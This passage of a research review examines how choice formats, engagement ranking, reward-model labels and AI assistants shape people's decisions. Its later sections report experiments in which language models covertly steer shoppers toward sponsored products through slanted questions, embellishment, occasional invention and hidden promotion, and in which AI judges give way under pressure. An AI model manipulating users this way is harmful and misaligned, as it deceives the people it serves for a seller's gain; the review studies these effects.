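Here that is five recommendations. If A were worth 4.5 units, it would be ten, because she would gain less each time. A user with a shorter horizon accepts A every time, so the algorithm gets no signal to stop recommending it. Users therefore have to be most patient when tempting content is nearly as good for them as what they came for, although they also lose less by giving in.

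A button for showing disinterest would reduce the user's burden. Suppose pressing it takes effort worth 0.1 units. She can press it whenever A appears and still accept A almost 40% of the time, because the system can now identify her from the button presses. This reduces her initial loss from 4 units to about 2.5, and the horizon she needs from 5 recommendations to about 3.5. In the model, pressing the button has to take some effort, but the button works best when that effort is small.

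These results depend on the strong assumptions that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and commit to a strategy. In the model, the algorithm responds optimally to the known behavior of each type of user, but it uses only whether a user accepts a recommendation, not how long she stays. Real users are unlikely to plan so carefully, which would make retraining harder than in the model. Real platforms can also use searches, skips and the time of day, which might make retraining easier. Shirali did not test the threshold on people, so the 40% figure illustrates the incentives and isn't an estimate for any actual service.

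### What users say about feeds ranked by engagement

The most direct test of whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want comes from Twitter (now X). For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

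The table compares the algorithm's tweets with the most recent ones. The unit for the differences is the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of the answers.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection slightly more, but they liked its political tweets less, and these were also much angrier. The difference in how much people liked the political tweets is modest. If the answers followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the algorithm would score higher than one from the chronological feed about 45% of the time. Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm serves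 the preferences people show in their behaviour but not the ones they state, especially on politics.

Across all tweets, behaviour and stated preference both favoured the algorithm, although the difference in stated preference was tiny. This is a reason not to overstate the conflict between them, and it fits Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that engagement can be a good guide for some content and a bad one for the rest. But the audit did not record which tweets each person engaged with, so it can't show that someone clicked on one tweet and said they preferred another. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and it captured each feed at a single moment.

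Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences can therefore produce a one-sided feed, which a designer might not want to encourage either. The simulation could only choose from about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of tweets might be able to find more civil ones from the other side.

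A newer study of the same platform, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), uses people's broader values. The researchers labelled the values expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 American users and examined how those values related to the posts' ranking. As the title indicates, they trace the mismatch between the feed and users' values to conflicts within engagement itself. If they are right, an operator could produce a feed at odds with its users' values just by following their behaviour.

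One study offers limited evidence that people would be happier with a feed built on what they say they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from less reliable sources. The researchers asked them to put together a feed for an imaginary person, to reduce the temptation to give respectable answers. Participants considered these feeds better and more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, but they were judging their own work and didn't have to use the feeds themselves.

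The study can't show how common such gaps are, because it excluded people who didn't have one. Its recruitment figures give a rough idea, since 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks showed a gap. But the group was small and already used social media for news, and the figure depends on how much disagreement the researchers counted as a gap.

People don't always prefer a feed based on their own statements, and the way a system asks for those statements may matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed generated from an interview about what they wanted, 29% preferred the baseline feed, and 23% had no preference. When other participants specified their preferences through a structured manual process, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% preferred the baseline. A designer who replaces clicks with stated preferences still has to choose a format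 for collecting them.

Behaviour can also move closer to stated preferences when a feed gives people more of what they asked for. *Compass* (2026) describes a field study of video feeds that users could steer by naming what they wanted to see more of or avoid. Compared with another system that also filtered out unwanted videos, people using Compass spent a larger share of their watch time on the kinds of videos they had asked to see more of. Their feeds also contained more of these videos, which could explain much of the difference. Still, the result is evidence that people will watch the content they say they want when a feed provides it.

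### Language models trained on comparisons

Developers face a similar problem when they train language models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically read two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and the label records only which one they picked. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores any response, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

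The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If two responses have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a person picks the one with score *a* is

1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a 1-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. The model treats inconsistent answers as random noise around one stable score for each response. In 2023, Bansal, Dang and Grover reported that ratings and pairwise comparisons often disagreed about which response was better. If such disagreements are systematic, no single set of scores can fit both formats. A developer who collects only comparisons could still get a reward model that fits them well and would see no sign of the problem.

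Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold the choices that developers record. Fifty online participants picked the better response from each of several pairs of AI responses and explained each choice on the next page. For four of the pairs, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. This failure to notice a swapped choice is called choice blindness. One participant picked an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

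The 91% figure doesn't measure how many training labels are wrong, because participants made their original choices before the swap and may have had good reasons for them. The page with the swapped response showed neither the alternative nor a label such as "A" or "B", so participants could notice the swap only by remembering an unfamiliar text. Some participants' explanations still matched the response they had chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, often only when asked about them at the end. The experiment shows that an explanation written afterwards is a poor check on a label, but it is weaker evidence that a different question would have produced a different choice.

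Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, when random picking would give 50%. This result is less dramatic but may matter more for training. If every pair has a correct answer, and the participants and the original labelers were equally good at finding it, each group would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

To see how much bad labels matter, Wu reversed some of them before training two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. The average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, which is how often they pick the response that people preferred. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although the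 ranking flipped for 11% of pairs.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. For the smaller model, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores flipped 40% of its rankings, while reversing the 30% with the clearest difference flipped 23%. People probably contradict themselves most on close pairs, so real inconsistency could be more harmful than the same number of random errors, though Wu did not measure how often people's labels change between formats.

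In a further test, the reward models picked the response they scored highest from up to 64 candidates for each of 200 requests. A reward model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than random picking, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. This is expected, because reversing half the labels at random removes all the information in them. But the score this reward model gave its chosen response still rose with the number of candidates. That would happen with any scoring rule, since the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of eight. A developer therefore can't treat a rising score as evidence that the responses are getting better.

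Developers who replace human annotators with AI judges still have to consider how the setting shapes the judges' answers. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the one they rejected. Nine models accepted this in no more than 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Much of this resistance depended on the models seeing their earlier reasoning. When the earlier answer contained only the choice, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still detected nearly every false claim. When Wu described the choice correctly but explicitly pressured the models to change it, the median model changed its choice in 91% of cases.

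### Telling an agent or showing it

An AI agent that buys flights or manages investments for someone also needs to know what she wants. She can write instructions or let the agent infer her preferences from her past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two methods in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, using 267 participants and Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5.

Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. One agent received the 13 choices and another received the prompt, and both predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs. An agent's decision could determine the participant's bonus, which gave participants a reason to take both tasks seriously.

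The agent that saw the choices predicted 74% of the new ones, the agent that read the prompt predicted 71%, and an agent with no information about the person predicted 65%. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the prompt. A standard economic model that estimated each person's attitude to risk from the same 13 choices predicted 75%, which suggests that the language model used them reasonably well. No method could have predicted every choice, because people often answer the same question differently.

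Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote a prompt from each person's 13 choices, an agent that read this prompt predicted 73% of the new choices. Some people made the classic inconsistent choices between gambles, such as preferring a sure prize to a risky one but switching when both chances of winning shrink in proportion. For each additional inconsistency of this kind, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent that read the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the agent that saw the choices. People with none of these inconsistencies did about equally well with either method. People whose preferences are hardest to describe with a simple rule may therefore lose the most when they have to write one.

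But the comparison favours choices, because the experiment also used choices to measure success. An agent that learns from choices and predicts more choices stays within one format, while an agent that reads a prompt has to move from one format to another. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, one format was a poor guide to the other. If Ellis and Huang had asked people to price the new lotteries, or to say afterwards which outcomes they were happy with, the three-point advantage might have shrunk or disappeared. Their result shows that past choices predict future choices slightly better than prompts do, but it doesn't establish that past choices are a better guide to what people want.

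People were also poor judges of which method suited them. The agent that saw the choices was more accurate for 46% of participants, the agent that read the prompt was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to pick an agent to act for them, only 56% of those for whom one was more accurate picked that one, which is not reliably better than chance. Letting users choose between the two methods would therefore not ensure that they get the more accurate one.

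An agent given both kinds of information needs a way to handle conflicts between them. The two Claude agents made different predictions in 25% of cases. When a third agent had both the choices and the prompt, it followed the prompt in 67% of these conflicts. Ellis and Huang repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found conflicts in 28% of cases, with the prompt followed in 49% of them. They suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they did not test this. A customer who gives an agent both her purchase history and her instructions may therefore get a different product depending on which company's model it runs on, and she would have no easy way to find out that her history and instructions had conflicted.

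## Systems that adapt the choice to the person

A platform that records more than one kind of response could predict how each customer would respond in each format, then show her the format that earns the platform the most.

To do this, a site would start by showing customers different formats at random and recording what they do. It would use these records to train a model that predicts how likely each customer is to take a given option in each format. On later visits, it would multiply each probability by the profit from the sale and use the format with the highest result. If the profit is the same in every format, the site just picks the format with the highest probability. The most it can change by switching formats is

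max *p*(*f*) − min *p*(*f*),

where *p*(*f*) is the predicted probability that the customer takes the target option in format *f*. This spread describes one person, while the format gap describes a group.

The table gives invented probabilities for three customers of a gambling site that earns more from $-bets.

| Customer | Takes the $-bet on the choice screen | Takes the $-bet on the pricing screen | Spread |
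|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Ben | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Clara | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 30 points |

If the site shows everyone the pricing screen, 60% end up with the $-bet. If it shows Ana the pricing screen and Ben the choice screen, 70% do, which is 15 points more than the 55% it would get by assigning screens at random. An ordinary test of the two screens would show a difference of only 10 points, because the screens affect Ana and Ben in opposite directions.

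The method works only if people's differences between formats are predictable. Loomes and Pogrebna's results suggest they can be, since people who put an unusually high value on one $-bet nearly always did the same for another, regardless of what they chose. If formats differ only in noise, the 50% limit described earlier still applies.

Prediction errors also make the spread look larger than it is. Suppose a customer takes the $-bet half the time on each screen, and the site estimates each probability from 25 of her visits. The two estimates will differ by about 11 percentage points on average, even though her true spread is zero. A predicted spread is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency until someone compares the predictions with what customers do on later visits.

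### Steering people through rewards

The closest experiments to this procedure changed rewards and the order of a task, not the format. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained systems to steer people in three simple online tasks. Training directly on people would have taken far too long, so they first built a stand-in using a recurrent neural network, a model that keeps a running memory of earlier events. It learned to predict a person's next action from records of other people doing the task under ordinary conditions.

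They then froze the network and trained a second system, the adversary, by trial and error against it. They rewarded the adversary according to how well the network's actions matched a chosen target. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In two of the tasks, the network kept a record of what each person had done so far, and the adversary used it to choose its next action.

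In one of these tasks, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. Its goal was to get people to pick one particular square as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 smiley faces to each square over the whole task.

The adversary could work within this limit because people saw only the result for the square they picked. In simulations, it rewarded the target square until the network chose it reliably, then assigned the other square's smiley faces when the network was unlikely to pick that square. One simulated player tended to try the other square, get nothing and return to the target. The adversary put smiley faces on the other square just as the player was returning, so the player didn't see them.

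The 157 people who faced this adversary picked the target square 70% of the time. Both squares had the same number of smiley faces available, but the adversary controlled which ones people found.

In another task, which had 350 trials, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It put more of the rare ones near the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake, but spread them out because people would probably have stayed alert if they had appeared close together. People made 11.7 errors on average, about 23% more than the 9.5 they made with a random order. This adversary received no information about each person's responses, so it exploited a weakness people share and did not adapt to the individual.

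The remaining task was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any amount with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. The first returned a lot in the early rounds to build trust, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. The second also encouraged people to invest, but later repaid them in proportion. If a person invested 10 units, for example, it returned about 30% of the tripled amount, leaving each player with about 20 units.

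| Task | People the network learned from | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices were the target, against an even split of 50% |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game, maximising earnings | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than random repayments or the fair adversary did |
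| Trust game, equalising earnings | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap between the players than under the other two conditions |

The comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The 50% in the top row is the split that equal numbers of smiley faces might suggest, not a control group's result. In the key-pressing task, the people who saw a random order took part before the researchers trained the adversary, so the two groups could have differed in other ways.

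None of these experiments varied how people were asked for their preferences, so they don't show that a system can reverse someone's preference by choosing how to ask. They do support the general method, because a model trained on records of ordinary behaviour predicted new people's behaviour well enough to help steer it.

The method was also less effective on real people. In the squares task, the adversary got the network to pick the target 76% of the time but people only 70% of the time, perhaps because the network had learned from a different population. An adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues had trained against a standard learning algorithm steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time, but steered the network trained on people only 58% of the time.

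A company selecting formats would have a similar problem if it had only ordinary records, because a model trained only on clicks would have no examples of how people set prices. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary can push a model into situations missing from its training data, where its predictions are poor. The company would need to test its formats on customers first, which a large platform could easily do.

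The stakes in these experiments were tiny, with a fee of 40 cents plus small bonuses in two of the tasks. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering" in *AIs influence on human decision making* (2021), a press release from CSIRO, the Australian science agency where he worked.

### An audit for steered behaviour

*Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, analyses how this kind of steering changes behaviour and proposes a way to detect it. The findings are best treated as preliminary, because the International Conference on Machine Learning's 2026 site lists the work twice, with different abstracts, and neither listing names a track or workshop.

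The researchers replaced the recurrent network with one that was easier to interpret because it had only four internal units. They then looked for its fixed points, which are the leanings toward an option that the network settles at if the same event keeps happening. When the event was picking one option and getting nothing, the fixed point was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 under an adversary. If these numbers are the log-odds of picking that option again, the probability rises from 44% to 75%. A person steered by the adversary would then tend to stick with an option that kept giving nothing, when they would ordinarily drift away from it.

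According to one of the two abstracts, the adversary reshapes the entire pattern of fixed points, but in the other, George and colleagues claim that it changes only some of them. Their results support the narrower claim, because the fixed points for rewarded choices in this task did not shift detectably.

In the audit, an inspector would fit the small network to each user's records, calculate the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag anyone whose result fell outside the range found in people whom nobody had steered. If that range covered 95% of such people, the audit would flag 50,000 of a million users on an honest platform, so comparing whole groups of users would be more informative than flagging individuals. The audit would also probably miss a site that exploits preference reversals, because Ana's choices and prices would each look normal and only the site's decisions about which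 to ask her for would be unusual.

George and colleagues also report that people's fixed points before steering predict how susceptible they are (a correlation of −0.60). They suggest using this to identify people at risk, but an operator could also use it to pick targets. The correlation may be partly an artefact. If susceptibility is the change from a person's starting point, anyone whose starting point was measured as too low will seem to rise more, and this alone would produce a negative correlation.

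### Software that predicts the effect of an extra option

*Avoiding Undesired Choices Using Intelligent Adaptive Systems* (Konigsberg, 2014) describes a recommender that predicts when adding an option will reverse a user's preference between the existing ones. Konigsberg, a scientist at General Motors, wanted to use such predictions to protect people from choices they might regret.

In one example, a hungry driver in an unfamiliar town gets two suggestions, a restaurant worth 10 to him and a music club worth 5. The system then suggests a music festival worth 7. The idea of the festival makes live music more appealing, which raises the value of the club from 5 to 20. The driver now chooses the club over the restaurant, although the system had already offered him both.

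The total value of option *k* in this model is

*U*(*k*) + Σ *a*(*k*, *i*),

where *U*(*k*) is its value alone and *a*(*k*, *i*) is what it gains from the presence of another option, *i*. The sum covers all the other options on the screen. To move someone from the restaurant to the club, the system looks for an extra option that adds more to the club than to the restaurant. This can fail in two ways. If the festival added only 3 to the club, the club would reach 8 and still lose to the restaurant. If the festival itself were worth 30, the driver would go there instead.

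The system would estimate these values from users' choices, since each choice implies that the selected option had the highest total. Adding the effects together keeps the problem manageable, because with 20 options the system has only 400 values to learn, even though there are more than a million possible sets of options to show. However, the model can't represent cases where the joint effect of two extra options differs from the sum of their separate effects.

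Konigsberg proposes two uses for the predictions. The system could warn a user that she normally prefers the other option and ask whether she is sure, or it could change the set of options so that she chooses what she usually prefers. It could identify undesirable reversals by looking for choices that break a user's habits, choices that people later regret or retract, and options that often make many people switch. He accepts that there is no clear test, because an extra option can also bring useful information, as when the driver learns from the festival that the town is known for its music.

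The same calculation could be used to cause reversals. To prevent a reversal, the software has to work out which extra option would cause it, and Konigsberg writes that understanding context "allows us to manipulate or predict user preference". An operator would only have to make the software aim for the choice that earns the most instead of the one the user usually makes. This use is an inference, and Konigsberg did not test even the protective version on people. The effects might also be small, since decoys, the best-known case of an extra option changing a ranking, often fail in experiments.

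His proposal also depends on how the system asks about preferences. The system may ask the user to rate an option after she has chosen it, to find out how much she values it on its own. If she chose a book eagerly but rates it low, Konigsberg would take this as a sign that the other books had made it look better. But she might have learned more about the book by reading it, or people might favour different books when rating than when choosing.

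### Running a money pump

Economists call the game that Slovic and Lichtenstein's experimenter described to inconsistent students a "money pump". Suppose David prices the $-bet at $5 and the P-bet at $4, but chooses the P-bet when he sees both. A trader can sell him the $-bet for $5, swap it for the P-bet, and buy the P-bet back for $4, gaining $1 per round.

The pump works only if David will buy at the price he would sell for, but people usually ask more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it. If David wanted $5 to sell the $-bet but would pay only $3 for it, the trader would lose $1 per round by selling him the $-bet for $3 and buying the P-bet from him for $4. A site that uses David's prices to decide which bet to enter him in doesn't have this problem, because it profits from how his prices rank the bets and needs no cycle of trades.

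Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, tested this kind of trading in the laboratory. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, notes that they focused on the total of predicted and unpredicted reversals. That total doesn't reliably show whether pricing still favours the $-bet, because it would also fall if people just made fewer random errors.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put people through a series of losing trades when their choices between bets conflicted with the prices they gave those bets. According to the summary by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, people who repeated the same tasks and lost money for each reversal quickly stopped reversing. They also applied the lesson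 to new pairs of bets.

Experience with a money pump can also make people more consistent in choices where no pump is operating. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found fewer preference reversals in hypothetical choices, including lotteries whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering their price for the $-bet. In a follow-up described by Loomes and colleagues, Cherry and Shogren (2007) got similar results by explaining money pumps with made-up examples instead of taking people's money.

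This learning may not have brought people closer to what they wanted. In the follow-up, people later put lower values on long shots outside the preference-reversal tasks as well, so they may have learned to distrust long shots in general.

Preference reversals can also fade without a money pump, though usually over several rounds. Braga mentions a 1971 experiment by Harold Lindman in which people's prices had moved closer to their choices by the sixth repetition. In Cox and Grether's repeated auctions, people's prices were mostly consistent with their choices after five rounds.

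In a 1982 experiment by Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel, people completed all the tasks, played one of their decisions for real, and then did the tasks again. According to Braga's figures, after that one round predicted reversals fell from 32.5% of decisions to 18.2%, while unpredicted ones rose from 5.6% to 8.4%, so the format gap narrowed from about 27 points to 10. The researchers had considered the effect of experience insignificant, but they measured reversals only as a share of the times people chose the P-bet.

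These people moved their choices toward their prices, whereas Cherry and colleagues found that people who had faced a money pump moved their prices toward their choices. Braga's figures imply that the share of choices favouring the P-bet fell from about 60% to 38%, while the share of prices favouring the $-bet rose slightly, from 67% to 71%. Becoming consistent therefore doesn't show which of a person's two original answers was right.

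### Why shops and feeds may teach less

A money pump teaches people quickly because the loss is certain and follows within minutes. In most preference-reversal experiments, a bad answer costs so little that people may not notice. Suppose Ana would accept $2 for the $-bet but asks for $4, and the experimenter draws an offer between $0 and $10. She loses only if the offer falls between $2 and $4, which happens one time in five and costs her $1 on average. Her expected loss is therefore 20 cents, or about 1 cent if the experiment then picks one of 18 decisions to count.

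Braga suspects that people fail to perceive such costs at all, and recommends playing out every decision during the experiment with immediate feedback. Later experiments partly support this advice. In *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, people's preferences became more consistent across gambles when they played the gambles out. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people watch the gambles being played before making any decisions. This reduced predicted reversals, but they remained more common than unpredicted ones.

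A gambling site's customers see how their bets turn out, but they learn little about the format from the results. The $-bet usually loses, whether Ana chose it or the site picked it from her prices. A shopper who buys headphones from a single-product page may like them well enough and never find out that she would have bought another pair from a comparison table. Similarly, people in the squares task never saw what the other square would have paid.

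Loomes and colleagues argue that ordinary consumers rarely meet an obvious money pump outside a confidence trick. They think people protect themselves from these tricks more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited doorstep offers, than by having consistent preferences. Such rules do little to protect someone who has opened a shopping app to buy something.

People can still learn from markets when a mistake costs them a lot. But in an experiment with repeated markets, Loomes and colleagues found that the difference between buying and selling prices faded, while preference reversals did not. If that result holds elsewhere, experience could make people easier to exploit, because it would remove the price difference that protects David from the trader but leave the reversal that the trader needs. No experiment described here tested this.

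Experience seems to correct some inconsistencies better than others. Loomes and colleagues also cite evidence that arbitrary anchors keep their influence in repeated markets, and that professional sports-card dealers sometimes value a larger set of cards less than a smaller one, as people do with the larger dinner set.

Some apparent learning may also come from copying prices. In the auctions that Cox and Grether used, the person with the lowest asking price sells and receives the second-lowest price. That price is usually well below what most people asked, so anyone who treats it as a clue to the bet's value will lower their own price next time. The effect should be strongest for $-bets, whose value people are less sure of. Reversals would then become rarer even if nobody had learned their own preferences. In a shop, the seller decides which prices customers see, so the same habit could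 let the seller raise or lower what customers think a product is worth.

Shoppers have some sources of feedback that the laboratory lacks. They can return products, read reviews, compare prices and buy the same thing again, so they may learn a lot about products they use often, but they have fewer chances to learn about a pension or a sofa. A system that adapts to each person could also respond to what that person learns. If Ana began to price long shots more cautiously, the system's predictions would change, and it would search for another format in which she still took the $-bet.

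## Conversational systems that steer decisions

A shopping assistant built on a language model can write each question after reading the customer's last answer, whereas most websites use questions that a designer wrote in advance. The assistant can choose what to ask first, which product feature to emphasize and when to ask for a decision. It can also change its approach if the customer starts to favor a product other than the one it is promoting. This lets it adapt several times within one conversation, while a site that selects a screen for each customer adapts between visits.

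Suppose Ana wants a coffee machine, and the assistant has found two that cost $300 each. Reviewers rate machine A's coffee 9 out of 10 and machine B's only 7, but B comes with $120 of vouchers for coffee beans. The shop earns more from B.

If the assistant asks "Which would you pick?", Ana picks A, because good coffee is the reason she wants a machine. If it asks "What is each worth to you?", she says $330 for A. She would pay $270 for B without the vouchers, so she adds $120 for them and says $390. The assistant points out that B is worth $90 more to her than it costs, while A is worth only $30 more, and puts B in her basket.

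Ana has the same facts in both conversations, so the shop exploits her inconsistency if it asks the pricing question in order to sell B. Her answers are invented, but her choice follows the prominence effect, and her pricing follows scale compatibility because the vouchers are already in dollars.

An assistant can also ask a second question when the first answer is unfavourable. If Ana picks A, it can ask the pricing question and treat that answer as her decision, whereas if she picks B, it can go straight to the checkout. In the Las Vegas casino, players chose the $-bet about half the time, and when they chose the P-bet they priced the $-bet higher 81% of the time. An assistant that stopped at the first favourable answer would have steered them to the $-bet about 90% of the time, barely more than the 88% it would get from prices alone, because few players reversed in the other direction.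 Asking again would help the assistant more with products where people reverse both ways, unless customers who heard the two questions a minute apart noticed the contradiction.

Assistants often narrow the comparison too. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of popular chatbots, found that ChatGPT stated a first-person preference for a product in 79% of the responses that recommended one, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. A customer who reads "I'd buy this one" may judge that product mostly on its own, even if the reply lists others. The audit did not test how customers react.

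Speech probably makes comparison harder still. Park, Han and Sela argue in *Splurging with Alexa* that spoken information puts more strain on memory because it is gone once heard, so voice assistants lead people to focus on attributes that are easy to evaluate and evoke feelings. If they are right, shoppers would give less weight to a CD changer's distortion when a voice assistant reads it out than when a table shows it beside a rival's.

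### Steering by choosing the question

An assistant can steer a customer with a question even if her preferences are stable. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated shoppers. One language model asked the shopper a question, and a separate recommender used the answer to pick one of two products. The recommender did not know which product had a sponsor.

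In one case, the products were two pairs of headphones with these prices and scores out of 10:

| | Price | Quality the question left out | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Headphones B | 114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The simulated shoppers were asked whether comfort or battery life mattered more. This question compared B's main strength, comfort, with battery life, on which the two pairs tied, and left out A's main strength. One shopper gave 68% of the weight to A's main strength, 22% to comfort and 10% to battery life. Another gave 22% to A's main strength and 68% to comfort. Both truthfully answered "comfort", and the recommender picked B for both.

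Li valued each product by adding up its weighted scores and subtracting a little for a higher price. By this measure, B was the right recommendation for the shopper who cared most about comfort (0.80 against 0.53 for A) but the wrong recommendation for the other shopper (0.52 against 0.76 for A). It is impossible to tell the two shoppers apart from the conversation.

Across 40 test cases, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a question designed to favour the sponsor. The slanted question made the recommendation worse in 12 cases and better in none. But Li had told the model to leave out the rival's strength. When Li told it only that the platform benefited from one product and that it should remain helpful, no recommendation changed. The experiment therefore shows that a slanted question can steer recommendations towards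 a sponsor, but gives no reason to think that a mild commercial incentive would lead a model to ask one.

Li's simulation doesn't involve inconsistent preferences, because the weights its shoppers placed on features such as comfort never changed. The slanted question worked by collecting the wrong information. A real shopper might also start to care more about comfort because the assistant asked about it, an effect the simulation could not capture.

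### Assistants that promote a product

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose one from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

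The detection score in the table is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

| Interface | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
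| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random picking would give 20%, so moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The two chats in the middle of that comparison had the same layout, so the increase from 26.8% to 61.2% came from what the model wrote. Salvi and colleagues found no reliable effect of the labels, but the margins of error allow for a reduction of as much as 12 percentage points. The labelled version also ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison less certain.

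The models praised sponsored books, but they also used caveats and warnings far more often for books without a sponsor and wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored ones. These two tactics were more strongly associated with participants choosing a sponsored book than praise was. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. A model may have used more caveats when a participant already seemed easy to persuade.

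Salvi and colleagues recorded embellished descriptions, appeals tailored to the reader, claims about a book's popularity and, rarely, outright invention. The experiment mixed selective information with argument, emotional language and occasional falsehood, so we cannot tell how many readers would have switched if the model had changed only how it asked for their preference.

After selecting a book, participants in the study could keep it or take $1 instead, and about a third kept it. The share was similar in all five groups, which Salvi and colleagues read as a sign that persuaded readers were genuinely convinced. But a reader who prefers a book to a dollar may still prefer the book she would have picked without the assistant. Testing for preference reversal would have required participants to rank the same books in a different format. The low keep rate suggests that many participants didn't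 care much about any of the books, which cost $7.40 on average, and people who care little are probably easier to redirect.

When participants learned which books the system had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had faced persuasion, or about one in seven of those who had kept it. Some of them may have given it up more because they disliked being manipulated than because they disliked the book.

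An earlier experiment came closer to an assistant that learns what a customer wants and then uses that knowledge. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a version of GPT-4 asked people about their preferences and steered them toward one of two products. The researchers varied which product it favoured and estimated that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other one. This comparison is a good measure of steering because only the target changed. But the assistant could describe the products as well as ask questions, so it is unclear how much the questions contributed to the 36%.

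### Paying more for a T-shirt

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) measured how much 265 people spent on an item of clothing on Amazon. They gave each person 15 euros and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Participants used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items within the budget.

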